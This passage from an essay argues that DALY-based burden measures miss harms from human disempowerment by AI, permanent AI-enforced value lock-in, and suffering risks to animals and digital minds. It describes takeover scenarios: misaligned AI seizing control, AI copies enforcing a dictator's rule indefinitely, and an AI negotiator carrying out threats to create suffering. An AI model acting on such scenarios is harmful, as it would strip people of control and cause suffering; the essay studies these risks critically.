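Now suppose that AI medicine halves the burden. The total falls by 1.40 billion DALYs a year, to 1.40 billion. That reduction is four times the present burden of ischaemic heart disease and stroke combined. Someone comparing DALYs before and after would record the loss of human control as the greatest health gain in history. If this outcome had a 10% chance of happening in a given year, its expected burden in the first year would be −140 million DALYs, and a higher probability would make the figure look even better.

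One can object that this credits disempowerment with gains that come from medicine. If people could keep control and have the same medicine, the difference in DALYs between the two worlds would be zero rather than negative. That comparison is right if the medicine would arrive anyway, but there may be a trade-off. Kulveit and colleagues expect that measures to preserve human influence would often sacrifice some of AI's benefits. If such measures delayed the medicine by ten years, the delay would add 14 billion DALYs, and nothing would be subtracted for the control that people kept.

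Resistance also looks worse than surrender when measured in DALYs. A revolt that restored human control but killed 100,000 people, each losing 50 years of life, would add 5 million DALYs, while surrender would add none. By the same calculation, a coup that killed 10,000 people would add half a million DALYs, less than 0.02 per cent of a normal year's burden, even if it left the other eight billion people under permanent dictatorship.

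### The harms of oppression that the GBD records

The GBD does record violent oppression. Its intentional injuries include self-harm, assault, war and "legal intervention" such as police enforcement, according to *Intentional injuries in the Eastern Mediterranean Region, 1990–2015*. *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality for 282 causes of death* reports that estimated deaths from conflict and terrorism more than doubled between 2007 and 2017.

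The Global Burden of Disease (GBD) study has a category for state violence outside war called "police conflict and executions". It covers civilians killed by police, police killed by civilians, and executions by governments. *Fatal police violence by race and state in the USA, 1980–2019* reports the GBD estimate of 8,770 such deaths worldwide in 2019. The United States, with 4% of the world's population, accounted for 13.2% of them.

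Deaths from state violence are a poor guide to how much freedom people have, because a government that arrests its opponents before they can gather may kill very few of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect an automated security service to be good at predicting and preventing unrest. If it succeeded, these deaths could fall towards zero as protest became impossible.

The study also estimates how much illness results from various risk factors. Hay and colleagues include forms of mistreatment such as bullying, violence by intimate partners and sexual violence against children. For each risk factor, researchers estimate how many people are exposed, how much the exposure raises the risk of particular diseases or injuries, and what the lowest-risk level of exposure would be. They then attribute part of the burden of those conditions to the risk factor, so a bullied child who develops no disorder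 adds nothing to the burden attributed to bullying.

The 88 current risk factors fall into three broad groups: environmental and occupational, behavioural, and metabolic. None of these clearly covers life under a government that people cannot remove. Censorship, surveillance, imprisonment without injury and the loss of a vote add to the total only if someone becomes ill, gets hurt or dies as a result. Disempowerment could in principle be added as a risk factor, but if everyone in the world had lost power, the illnesses it caused would be hard to estimate because no unaffected group would remain for comparison.

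### Whether lost power shows up later as lost health

A defender of DALYs could accept all this and reply that the harm will eventually show up in health data. Rulers who don't answer to the public tend to neglect it, so people who lose power should get worse care and die earlier. *The relationships between democratic experience, adult health, and cause-specific mortality* (Bollyky, Templin and colleagues, 2019), which used data from 170 countries, provides the best evidence for this reply.

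They picked out 15 countries that had clearly become democracies between 1980 and 2000 and had remained so until at least 2015. For each one, they combined data from 55 lasting autocracies into an artificial comparison country with similar income, schooling, urbanisation and child mortality. Ten years after the transition, life expectancy at age 15 was on average 3% higher in the new democracies than in the comparison countries. (The figures leave out deaths from HIV, because foreign donors had paid for HIV treatment under both kinds of government.)

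Bollyky and colleagues also scored each country's "democratic experience", which accumulates over the years a country spends as a democracy. The average country's increase over 20 years was associated with a fall of almost 10% in deaths from cardiovascular disease and about 9% in deaths from tuberculosis, but it had no significant effect on deaths from HIV, diabetes, maternal conditions or mental disorders. The diseases for which deaths fell tend to need clinics, trained staff and years of treatment, and they get less foreign aid. When the researchers removed free and fair elections from the score, its association with several of these causes of death was no longer statistically significant. They take this to mean that governments provide better care when voters can remove them from office.

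This evidence is observational, and democracies differ from autocracies in many ways that are hard to adjust for. *Democracy Matters for Child Health* notes that most earlier studies found a health benefit, but a few found little or no effect. Still, the effect is plausible, and one can use it to estimate how much of the harm DALYs might capture.

Suppose that disempowerment reverses the gain and shortens lives by 3%. That is 0.03 of a year lost for each year lived, so for eight billion people it comes to

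$$8 \text{ billion} \times 0.03 = 240 \text{ million DALYs a year}$$

This is about 9% of the 2023 burden, and slightly more than the 212 million DALYs that *Global burden and strength of evidence for 88 risk factors* attributes to COVID-19 in 2021. The estimate is on the high side in one respect, because it includes children and people who already live under autocracy. Even so, it is only about a sixth of the 1.40 billion DALYs that AI medicine averted in the example. With both effects included, the world would still appear 1.16 billion DALYs a year better off.

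The true figure could be much larger or close to zero. Past autocracies needed healthy workers and soldiers, but a government that needed neither might let health decline by much more than 3%, and in absolute disempowerment people would go hungry. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction. They quote AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that killed everyone. DALYs would measure the harm in these futures, though perhaps only after people had lost the power to prevent it.

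But people can get good health care even when their rulers do not answer to them. Ethiopia, Myanmar, Rwanda and Uganda each added more than ten years to life expectancy between 1996 and 2016, under governments that held elections the opposition could not win. Foreign aid paid for much of this. Cheap AI medicine might also lengthen lives in a disempowered population, and the link Bollyky and colleagues found between power and health could then disappear.

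Even where the link holds, DALYs measure only part of the loss. Health statistics would list the 240 million DALYs under heart disease, tuberculosis and so on, with nothing to connect them to a loss of control. If doctors then cured the heart disease, its DALYs would disappear, but the people would be as powerless as before.

### What people lose if they stay healthy and content

Disempowerment might never harm anyone's health, and AI systems might also keep people contented. Sienicki and Sienicki note that whether this would be a catastrophe depends partly on a value judgement about which forms of influence matter. Moral philosophers disagree about that judgement.

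On a welfare-only view, an outcome can be bad only because of how well people's lives go, so whether losing control to AI is bad depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and suffering matter, people who remain content lose nothing, and better medicine leaves them better off overall. If a good life means getting what one wants, everyone who wants a say in the future loses something, even if they never find out. But AI that can shape culture might also shape desires, and people who stopped wanting a say would then lose nothing on this view. Some philosophers count autonomy as part of wellbeing whether or not a person wants it, so they would consider the loss of control a direct loss of wellbeing.

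Even someone who cares only about pleasure has reasons to worry about losing control. Contented people might have had far better lives if they could still direct the economy towards their own ends, which is why Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss even when living standards never fall. People without power also cannot reverse a decline in how they are treated. But both arguments concern welfare that people might have had or might lose later, and they would fail if the AI systems were reliably good at looking after people.

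The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which assesses well-being by what people are really able to do and be. In Sen's best-known example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but the person who fasts could eat. A disability weight for undernourishment would be the same for both. Likewise, a person whose AI guardians arrange a pleasant life may be as healthy as one who chose that life, but has fewer real options. Sen also distrusts contentment as evidence of well-being, because people in bad circumstances often adjust their hopes to what seems possible.

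Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, which includes being able to take part effectively in political choices. She argues that a just society must secure a minimum level of each, and that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. DALYs, by contrast, add all losses together, so a gain in one place can cancel a loss elsewhere. On Nussbaum's view, no improvement in medicine could compensate for the loss of political control.

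A large group of voters can remove a government, even though a single vote almost never decides an election. Disempowerment would take that collective ability away. AI making most decisions would not be enough to show that this had happened. Sienicki and Sienicki think people need a practical way to challenge decisions, change the goals and take back what they have delegated, but do not need to supervise every action or understand every system.

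Others value self-government for its own sake. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. A small group that used AI to take power would have the same power over everyone else, however well it treated them. Gradual disempowerment fits Pettit's account less easily, since there may be no master, only companies and governments responding to competition. People who think a community should decide its own future would object to both. By that standard, people who already live under a dictatorship have less to lose, but they would still lose the chance of it one day falling.

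## Permanent lock-in of values, and why yearly counts miss it

Totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the most extreme of them did not last long. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether their short duration was inevitable or lucky. If it was luck, a future regime could last far longer, and its duration might matter more than how many people it killed in any one year.

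Nazi Germany fell after less than 13 years because it lost a war, and Caplan sees no sign that Germans would otherwise have removed Hitler. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions of their subjects starved. Change came from their successors. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers return to something close to private farming, and Gorbachev lost control of his reforms. Caplan thinks such leaders lost faith in the system largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime that shut out the rest of the world would fall behind its rivals and might eventually lose a war to them.

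There would be no freer countries outside a world government, and a ruler who never aged would not need a successor. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if medicine could have kept them healthy.

### How AI could make a regime last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They define values as locked in when the range of values that powerful people or AI systems might ever adopt has shrunk sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. This includes cases where rulers could change course but never will.

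Founders' wishes normally get distorted as they pass down the generations. Writing helps, but nobody can ask the authors of the Bible about a moral problem raised by new technology. An AGI could learn its founders' views in great detail, and later generations could consult it about cases the founders never imagined. Keeping several copies would protect it from accidents. Suppose there are ten copies in different places, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in a given year, and the institution replaces any lost copy before the next year. The chance of losing all ten in one year is

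$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

or about one in 100 billion over a billion years. The sum assumes that accidents are independent, so it does not cover a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack on every site.

An AI might still change its values as it acts on them, because it has to keep learning about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could refer hard decisions to fresh copies of the original system, brief each copy differently and have them discuss the answer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. An institution that feared new ideas enough could also ban philosophical enquiry or halt technological progress.

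A dominant government could enforce its rule with loyal AI systems that far outnumbered potential rebels, instead of depending on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. It would need only enough surveillance to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who trains an AI to imitate him and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies would not age, so the regime would never need a successor. It might also design new citizens, human or digital, to approve of their ruler, and would then hardly need surveillance.

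Outside competition would end if one country or alliance came to dominate the world. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Even without a dominant power, rival governments could sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it. If defence became much easier than attack, each government could hold its territory indefinitely.

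### Reasons to doubt that lock-in would happen or last

Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that such institutions are feasible, and say much less about how likely anyone is to build them. They think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens. But this requires AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to build. They expect this problem to be easier for a dominant institution, which could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. If nobody solves it, they expect misaligned AI to take control from humans instead.

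The evidence that ageing limits dictatorships is weaker than the examples of Stalin and Mao suggest. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so longer lives alone would not make their regimes permanent.

Caplan thinks lasting totalitarianism is unlikely. In a 2008 Econlib post, he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand, which averages about one chance in 20,000 per year. He also doubts that one country could use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest, because modern communications would let rivals catch up too soon. He wrote this long before today's AI systems. Whether rivals could catch up in time depends on how fast AI improves. A lead of a few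 months would mean little if progress were slow, but could be decisive if AI were rapidly improving itself.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate competition, resistance and social change. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as a weak point of that argument. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

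A more general reason for doubt is that few political arrangements have lasted long. Even a small risk of collapse adds up if it stays constant. At 1% a year, a regime has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

MacAskill replies that the risk might not stay constant. Rulers who are secure for ten years can use that time to make themselves secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Say the risk of collapse is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next 20 and 2.5% in the 40 after that, and keeps halving as the periods double. The chance that the regime never falls is

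$$(1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.05)(1 - 0.025) \cdots \approx 0.81$$

So whether lock-in would decay depends largely on whether rulers can keep reducing the risk this quickly. Past regimes provide little evidence, because none could store its goals in a machine or do without human soldiers. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through events other than extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate and Caplan's 5% are both personal judgements, so neither gives a firm basis for calculating an expected burden.

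### Two regimes with the same yearly burden

The GBD sorts losses by cause and year, so it has no place to record how long a regime would last, even if someone knew exactly.

A world dictatorship that collapses after ten years and one that never collapses could each cause 20 million DALYs a year through executions and neglected health care.

| DALYs counted | Ten-year regime | Permanent regime |
|---|---|---|
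| In the first year | 20 million | 20 million |
| Over the lives of people alive at the start | Just under 200 million | 900 million |
| Over 1,000 years | 200 million | 20 billion |

The two regimes have identical first-year scores. If they were also equally probable, a ranking based on those scores would give them equal priority for prevention.

Counting all the harm to people alive at the start helps a little. Spread over eight billion people, 20 million DALYs a year is 0.0025 per person. If those people live for another 45 years on average, the permanent regime causes them 8 billion × 45 × 0.0025 = 900 million DALYs, about 4.5 times as many as the ten-year regime. But this count stops when the last of them dies, so a regime that lasted 120 years would get the same score as one that lasted a million. A longer count has to include people who are not yet born, and philosophers disagree about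 whether and how to count them.

The assumption of equal yearly harm may also understate how much the burden table misses. According to Caplan, totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and after Stalin the Soviet Union kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He adds that drugs or genetic engineering might one day make people so docile that their rulers would rarely need violence. The most durable regime could then have one of the lowest yearly burdens. If it caused 1 million DALYs a year, it would take 200 years to equal the ten-year regime's total.

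### Ord's measure of the loss over all future time

A measure proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, does take duration into account. He imagines a graph with time along the bottom and the value of humanity at each moment on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the total value of humanity's future. If an event changes the curve from *v*(*t*) to *v**(*t*) without changing the date τ at which humanity ends, the loss is the area between the two curves:

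$$\text{loss} = \int_0^{\tau} [v(t) - v^*(t)] \, dt$$

Suppose each dictatorship lowers the value of every year it lasts by the same amount, δ. The total loss is 10δ for the ten-year regime and τδ for the permanent one, where τ is the number of years humanity has left. If that is a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, the permanent regime is 100,000 times worse. The same formula can account for effects that fade. If the permanent regime's effects shrink by 1% a year, the total loss is only about 100δ.

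Ord's model also changes the earlier comparison between losing control, which added no DALYs, and a ten-year delay to AI medicine, which added 14 billion. In Ord's model, delaying all progress by ten years costs about ten times the difference between the value of humanity's last year and that of the present year, however long the future lasts. If the present year is worth 1 and the last year 3, the delay costs 20. A lock-in that lowered the value of every year by just 0.1 would cost 100,000 over a million years. (The sum assumes that the delay does not also postpone humanity's end, in which case it might cost nothing.)

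In the model, raising the chance of surviving a near-term extinction danger from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125, which is the same as making every future year 1.25% better. Ord warns that few improvements last that long, because someone else would usually have made them later. Improving a society's values just before they become fixed may be an exception.

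The model assumes that value can be at least roughly measured and added up over time. As Ord acknowledges, it leaves out any wrong a dictatorship does to its subjects apart from its effect on value. He does not discount future value, since he sees no reason to care less about people just because they live later. Nobody knows τ or the shape of either curve, so the model is more useful for showing what a loss depends on than for producing a score.

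### The value of keeping a decision reversible

Lock-in can be harmful even before anyone knows whether the chosen values are bad, because it prevents people from acting on what they learn later. Economists have studied this problem since 1974, when Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, analysed irreversible decisions such as building on wild land. The OECD uses their term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying such a decision.

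Consider a world government that can give AI the job of enforcing its constitution for ever, starting either now or one period later. Locking in now is worth 10 units in the first period, because it ends political conflict, while waiting is worth 4. In the second period the constitution is worth 100 if its values are sound, which has a 60% chance, and 0 if they are badly flawed. A government that waits can also switch to a safer constitution worth 50. The expected values are:

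- lock in now: 10 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 70
- wait but learn nothing: 4 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 64
- wait and learn whether the values are sound: 4 + 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 84

A government that learns nothing keeps the original constitution, because its expected value is 60 and the safer one's is 50. Waiting is then worth 64 and locking in now is worth 70, so anyone who ignored the possibility of learning would lock in now. But if the government will discover any flaw in time, waiting is worth 84. The 20 units gained over waiting without learning are the quasi-option value.

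Locking in gives up those 20 units immediately but has not yet harmed anyone, so a burden table would show nothing at that point. If the values turned out to be sound, the table would never show anything, even though the decision was a bad gamble.

Waiting is also risky, because someone else might seize power during the first period and impose a constitution worth 0. If the chance of that is *r*, waiting is worth 4 + 80(1 − *r*), which falls below 70 once *r* exceeds 17.5%. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think that some permanent rules may be needed to keep bad values from becoming permanent. They suggest an institution that resists any change not made through approved routes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

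### Pleasant futures that fall far short

A locked-in society might be healthy, happy and free, yet much worse than what people could have achieved. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, without war or environmental destruction, and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others.

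Such a society might still treat digital minds as property. It might also have a mistaken idea of what makes a life good, and fill the future with blissful beings that have no real autonomy or friendships. Or it might stay small when it could have spread to other stars. On some moral views, each of these mistakes would lose most of the value the future could have had, and the people living there might never notice.

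MacAskill and Moorhouse define amounts of value using gambles. A future has half the value of the best feasible one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between that best future and near-term extinction. They admit that giving a wonderful society a low value on this scale is unintuitive, but suggest that a future's value might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, a future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the other is worth only 0.1, although its average score is 0.82.

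Much depends on multiplying the factors rather than averaging them. With an average, one bad score would lower the total only to a limited extent, and most pleasant futures would score fairly close to the best. Multiplication is reasonable when one factor is worthless without another, as happiness would be if nobody existed to feel it. It is less obviously right for diversity, since a world of happy people with similar tastes does not seem almost worthless.

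DALYs cannot measure this kind of shortfall. A common-sense utopia that had abolished disease and early death would have a burden of zero, which is the lowest possible score, so even a better future could not score lower.

DALYs already count some missed improvements. The WHO's life table assumes longer lives than any country has reached, so some of the burden consists of years that medicine cannot yet provide. This weakens the argument that DALYs should leave out a missed better future because a missed improvement is not a burden, and because helping those who suffer seems more urgent than making happy lives happier. A stronger objection concerns the choice of standard. Most people can accept a long and healthy life as a standard for health, but they disagree deeply about the best possible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that some environmentalists would want to leave most of space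 untouched, which other people would regard as an enormous waste.

Whether a lock-in counts as a loss can depend on the standard of comparison. When MacAskill and Moorhouse draw each of the five factors at random, a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034. They put the best feasible future at about 0.48, so locking in the 0.034 future loses 93% of the value that was possible. But the average future is worth only about 0.031. If humanity would survive either way, locking in the 0.034 future slightly raises expected value, and it would not count as an existential catastrophe on the definition Greaves prefers.

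## Suffering worse than death and suffering outside the human population

DALYs are a poor measure of suffering risks because their disability weights cannot exceed 1 and they cover only humans. The restriction to humans may matter more, because most of the victims could be animals or digital minds.

### What the ceiling does to the arithmetic

Terminal cancer has a disability weight of 0.569 without pain relief and 0.540 with it, according to *Health and happiness research topics—Part 2*, an essay on improving health measures. Relieving a dying patient's pain for a year thus averts 0.029 DALYs, so about 35 years of pain relief count as much as preventing the loss of one year to death. The difference is small partly because disability weights are capped at 1, the weight given to death, and partly because the survey respondents behind the weights compared people's health, and morphine does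 not make a dying person much healthier.

The ceiling also means that DALYs can never count a death as relief. A year lived in a state with weight *w* adds *w* to the burden, while a year lost to death adds 1. Dying just before that year begins therefore raises the burden by 1 − *w*, which cannot be negative. Even if a prisoner begs to die, 30 years of torture at the maximum weight adds 30 DALYs, the same as if the prisoner had died on the first day with 30 years left to live.

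The GBD's designers deliberately excluded states worse than death, at least in part because they wanted to measure loss of function rather than quality of life.

### Scores below zero

Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to judge whether treatments are worth their cost. It scores a year in full health as 1 and being dead as 0, the reverse of the DALY scale. Most QALY scales allow negative values for states worse than death.

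Researchers often find these values with the time trade-off method. An interviewer describes a health state and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. If the answer is eight, the state has a value of 0.8. This question fails when the respondent would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state, so the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks again.

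Schneider (2021), in *The QALY is ableist*, gives an example. A respondent is indifferent between five healthy years followed by death and ten healthy years followed by ten years in the bad state. If the state's value is *v*, then

$$5 \times 1 = 10 \times 1 + 10 \times v$$

and *v* is −0.5. The respondent would give up five healthy years to avoid ten bad ones. On the DALY's reversed scale this would be a weight of 1.5, so a death that spared someone a year in the state would reduce the burden by half a DALY.

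In Britain, researchers usually describe health with the EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A "value set" turns each combination of answers into a number. In the UK value set from the 1990s, 84 of the 243 possible states had negative values, and the worst was −0.594. A newer version has five severity levels per question instead of three. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), based on interviews with 1,200 adults, reports a minimum of −0.567 for this version. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt the new values (Lamb, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, 2026).

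The two minimums are close, but an earlier value set for England, described in *Valuing health-related quality of life*, had a minimum of only −0.285 and put 5.1% of states below zero. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains that the institute rejected this set because independent reviewers had concerns about the data and modelling.

Switching from DALYs to QALYs therefore raises the maximum severity that can be recorded only modestly. The worst state in the new UK EQ-5D value set corresponds to a disability weight of about 1.57. It combines extreme pain and depression with an inability to walk, wash or carry on daily life, but it is still an illness, and no EQ-5D state describes torture.

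*Health and happiness research topics—Part 2* argues that even these minimums are implausibly high, since they imply that nobody should give up one healthy day to avoid a day of the most intense suffering illness can cause. This could matter a lot for priorities. If the most severe depression were currently valued at 0.5 but the correct value were −4, health services would credit a year's relief with only 0.5 QALYs when it was worth 5.

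### How far below zero?

The lowest value a respondent can give a health state depends on how researchers design the interview. In the British interviews of the 1990s, respondents who thought a state was worse than death divided ten years between that state and full health, in steps as small as three months, until they judged the combination as bad as immediate death. Someone who would accept only three months in the state, even with nine years and nine months (117 months) of full health, gave it a value of −117/3, or −39. The minimum would have been −9 with one-year steps and −119 with one-month steps.

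One answer of −39 cancels 39 answers of 1, so a few respondents could determine an average. The researchers rescaled the negative answers to make the minimum −1. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) calls this kind of judgement arbitrary and notes that health economists have not agreed on a lower limit.

The newer interviews cannot record a value below −1, because respondents have only ten healthy years to give up for ten bad ones. In one experiment the minimum was about −1.5 when the healthy period was twice as long as the bad one, and about −4 when it was five times as long. *The use of composite time trade-off and discrete choice experiment methods* describes a participant with experience of mental illness who refused to enter the worst state however many healthy years came first, which implies a value of minus infinity.

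Negative values, which rate a state as worse than death, are common but barely correlate with severity. In a valuation study of 1,000 people in Singapore, 32.6% of the values were negative. The correlation with severity was −0.614 among positive values, as expected if worse states get lower values, but only −0.016 among negative values. The average negative value even rose slightly, from −0.98 for the mildest states to −0.89 for the most severe. Results from Canada, China, the Netherlands and Thailand were similar.

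*A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) argues that this pattern is a statistical illusion. Only people who readily call a state worse than dead give negative values to mild states. As states get worse, more people cross that threshold, and their first negative values are just below zero, which pulls the average up while everyone else's values fall. The paper therefore fits a separate line to each of 983 Dutch respondents' answers. Values fell more steeply with severity among people who gave more negative answers, as this explanation predicts.

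Jakubczyk (2023), in *Re-revisiting the Utilities of Health States Worse than Dead*, checked whether that test could have come out differently. He randomly shuffled the negative values in data from 1,510 Polish respondents, which removed any link with severity, and the test gave the same result. When he instead simulated negative values that tracked severity for each person, a clear overall correlation appeared. Real data have no such correlation, so his conclusion that the answers are insensitive to severity looks right.

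The wording of the question also affects whether people rate a state as worse than dead. *This Dead or That Dead* (2024) reports an online experiment with 361 participants. Adding healthy years before the bad ones made the odds of a "worse than dead" judgement 2.7 times as high as in the ordinary time trade-off. A version that focused on improvements in quality of life cut those odds to less than a fifth. So there is good evidence that many people think some lives are worse than being dead, but very little evidence about how much worse.

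### Whether death should mark zero

Sampson and colleagues would solve these problems by leaving death out of the interviews. Dead people generate no QALYs because they have no years to live, so Sampson and colleagues see no need for anyone to rank being dead among states of health. People's answers about death also depend on things other than health, such as attitudes to euthanasia. The scale's zero point could instead be the worst state the questionnaire describes, the worst state a respondent can imagine, or unconsciousness.

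Moving the zero point, however, changes the value of extending life relative to curing illness. Suppose full health has a value of 1, an illness has a value of 0.5 and the worst state has a value of −0.5. An extra year of life with the illness is then worth 0.5, and so is curing the illness for a year. If the worst state becomes 0 and full health stays at 1, the illness moves to 0.67. The extra year is now worth 0.67 and the cure 0.33, so extending life has become twice as valuable as curing the illness. The new scale also restores the DALY's ceiling, because no life can have a negative value on it.

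Schneider objects to negative values on moral grounds. If Alice has an illness valued at −0.1 and a new treatment would give her ten more years at no extra cost, an economic evaluation records the treatment as a loss of one QALY and recommends against it. Yet the −0.1 comes from members of the public, most of whom have never had the illness, and Alice may be enjoying her life. When about 45,000 people in Sweden valued their own current health, even the worst state was valued at 0.34. In another Swedish survey, of people aged 65 and over, about 45% of those in states with negative values in the old UK set said they were happy or fairly happy.

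The effect can be hard to see in a group. Suppose the treatment costs £36,000 per patient, and the health service pays up to £20,000 per QALY. Bob and Claire have the same disease, with values of 0.2 and 0.4, and ten more years each would give them 6 QALYs in total for £72,000, or £12,000 per QALY. If Alice joins them, the total is 5 QALYs for £108,000, or £21,600 each, and nobody gets the treatment. If her life counted as 0 instead of −0.1, the price would be £18,000 and all three would get it. (Schneider's own version of this example divides total costs by average gains, so these figures differ.)

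This is a strong objection to letting strangers decide whose life is worth extending, but it does not show that no life is worse than death. Schneider accepts that people may judge their own lives to be worse than death and refuse treatment. The Swedish values probably miss some of the worst cases, since people with severe dementia cannot answer a survey. The victims of a cruel regime may be unable to refuse or escape, and if they would rather die, a rule that values every life at zero or more overrides their judgement. But a forecaster who assigns −5 to the lives of future people is guessing about strangers, as the public did about Alice.

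### Suffering risks and how AI could cause them

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor argued for studying suffering risks. Like the definition given earlier, theirs compared the suffering with all that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group that published their essay, later adopted a relative definition, under which the suffering must be significant compared with the amount expected in the future. If civilisation spreads through space, a population of trillions of trillions could contain more suffering than all of history even if nearly everyone in it were happy. That suffering would meet the first definition but might not meet the second.

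Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) distinguishes between incidental suffering, which is a side effect of something else, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering that occurs in nature. AI could contribute to each kind, and three routes get most of the attention.

Indifference is one possible cause of suffering on a large scale. Baumann's model is factory farming, where people who want cheap meat cause enormous suffering that hardly any of them want. AI could make such farming cheaper or help spread it beyond Earth. Companies or AI systems might also run huge numbers of digital workers or simulated creatures. If these can suffer, whoever runs them might have no commercial reason to care.

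Conflict could also cause suffering. An AI system negotiating for a government, or for itself, might threaten to create suffering because its opponent cares about preventing it. If the opponent refuses to give in, the system might carry out the threat to keep its future threats credible. Baumann has suggested giving AI systems a "surrogate goal", such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. If a system cared as much about preventing the sphere as about preventing suffering, an opponent could threaten to make the sphere instead, and carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. This works only if opponents believe the system has the goal.

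The remaining route is malice. In a 2020 essay, Althaus and Baumann argue that people with strongly sadistic or psychopathic traits have often won power, and give Hitler, Stalin and Mao as examples. If AI made such a ruler's regime permanent, the ruler could keep people suffering indefinitely, with no hope of a successor who would stop it.

Eight billion people in permanent agony could add at most 8 billion DALYs a year. Digital minds would add none, even if a trillion of them were in agony.

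### Whether AI systems can suffer

Nobody knows whether any AI system can feel anything. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 "indicator properties" drawn from leading scientific theories of consciousness. One theory, for example, requires a limited-capacity workspace that shares information with many specialised parts of the mind. They concluded that none of the systems they examined was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building a system with these properties. They assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some philosophers and neuroscientists deny.

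A language model's behaviour is hard to interpret as evidence of suffering. In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues had language models play a game for points in which the best-scoring choice came with a stated amount of pain. Several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave up points once the stated pain was high enough. In a person, this would be good evidence of disliking pain, but the models had learned from a vast amount of human writing about avoiding pain, so they might make the same choices without feeling anything.

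Self-reports have the same weakness, unless researchers can check them against what happens inside the model. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tried this in 2025 by inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best models named the concept about 20% of the time. Some of their reports therefore depend on their internal states, but this is not evidence that they suffer.

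Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 specialists in 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems with subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030 and a 65% chance by 2100. Many respondents expected that within a decade of the first one, digital minds could together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans. They disagreed about whether that welfare would be positive or negative. People who study digital minds are probably more inclined than most to think them possible, but the medians were similar in a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Both sets of estimates are for subjective experience in general, so the chance of digital suffering must be lower.

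### Extending burden measures to animals

The evidence that animals suffer is much better, at least for mammals and birds. Even so, some versions of the DALY that include animals count only what people lose. In 2018 Paul Torgerson and colleagues proposed the zDALY for diseases that spread between animals and humans. It adds the value of lost livestock to the ordinary DALYs, after converting that value into years by dividing it by average annual income. If a farmer loses animals worth $2,000 in a country with an average income of $1,000 a year, the loss adds two years. An animal that suffers badly but keeps its market value adds nothing to the total.

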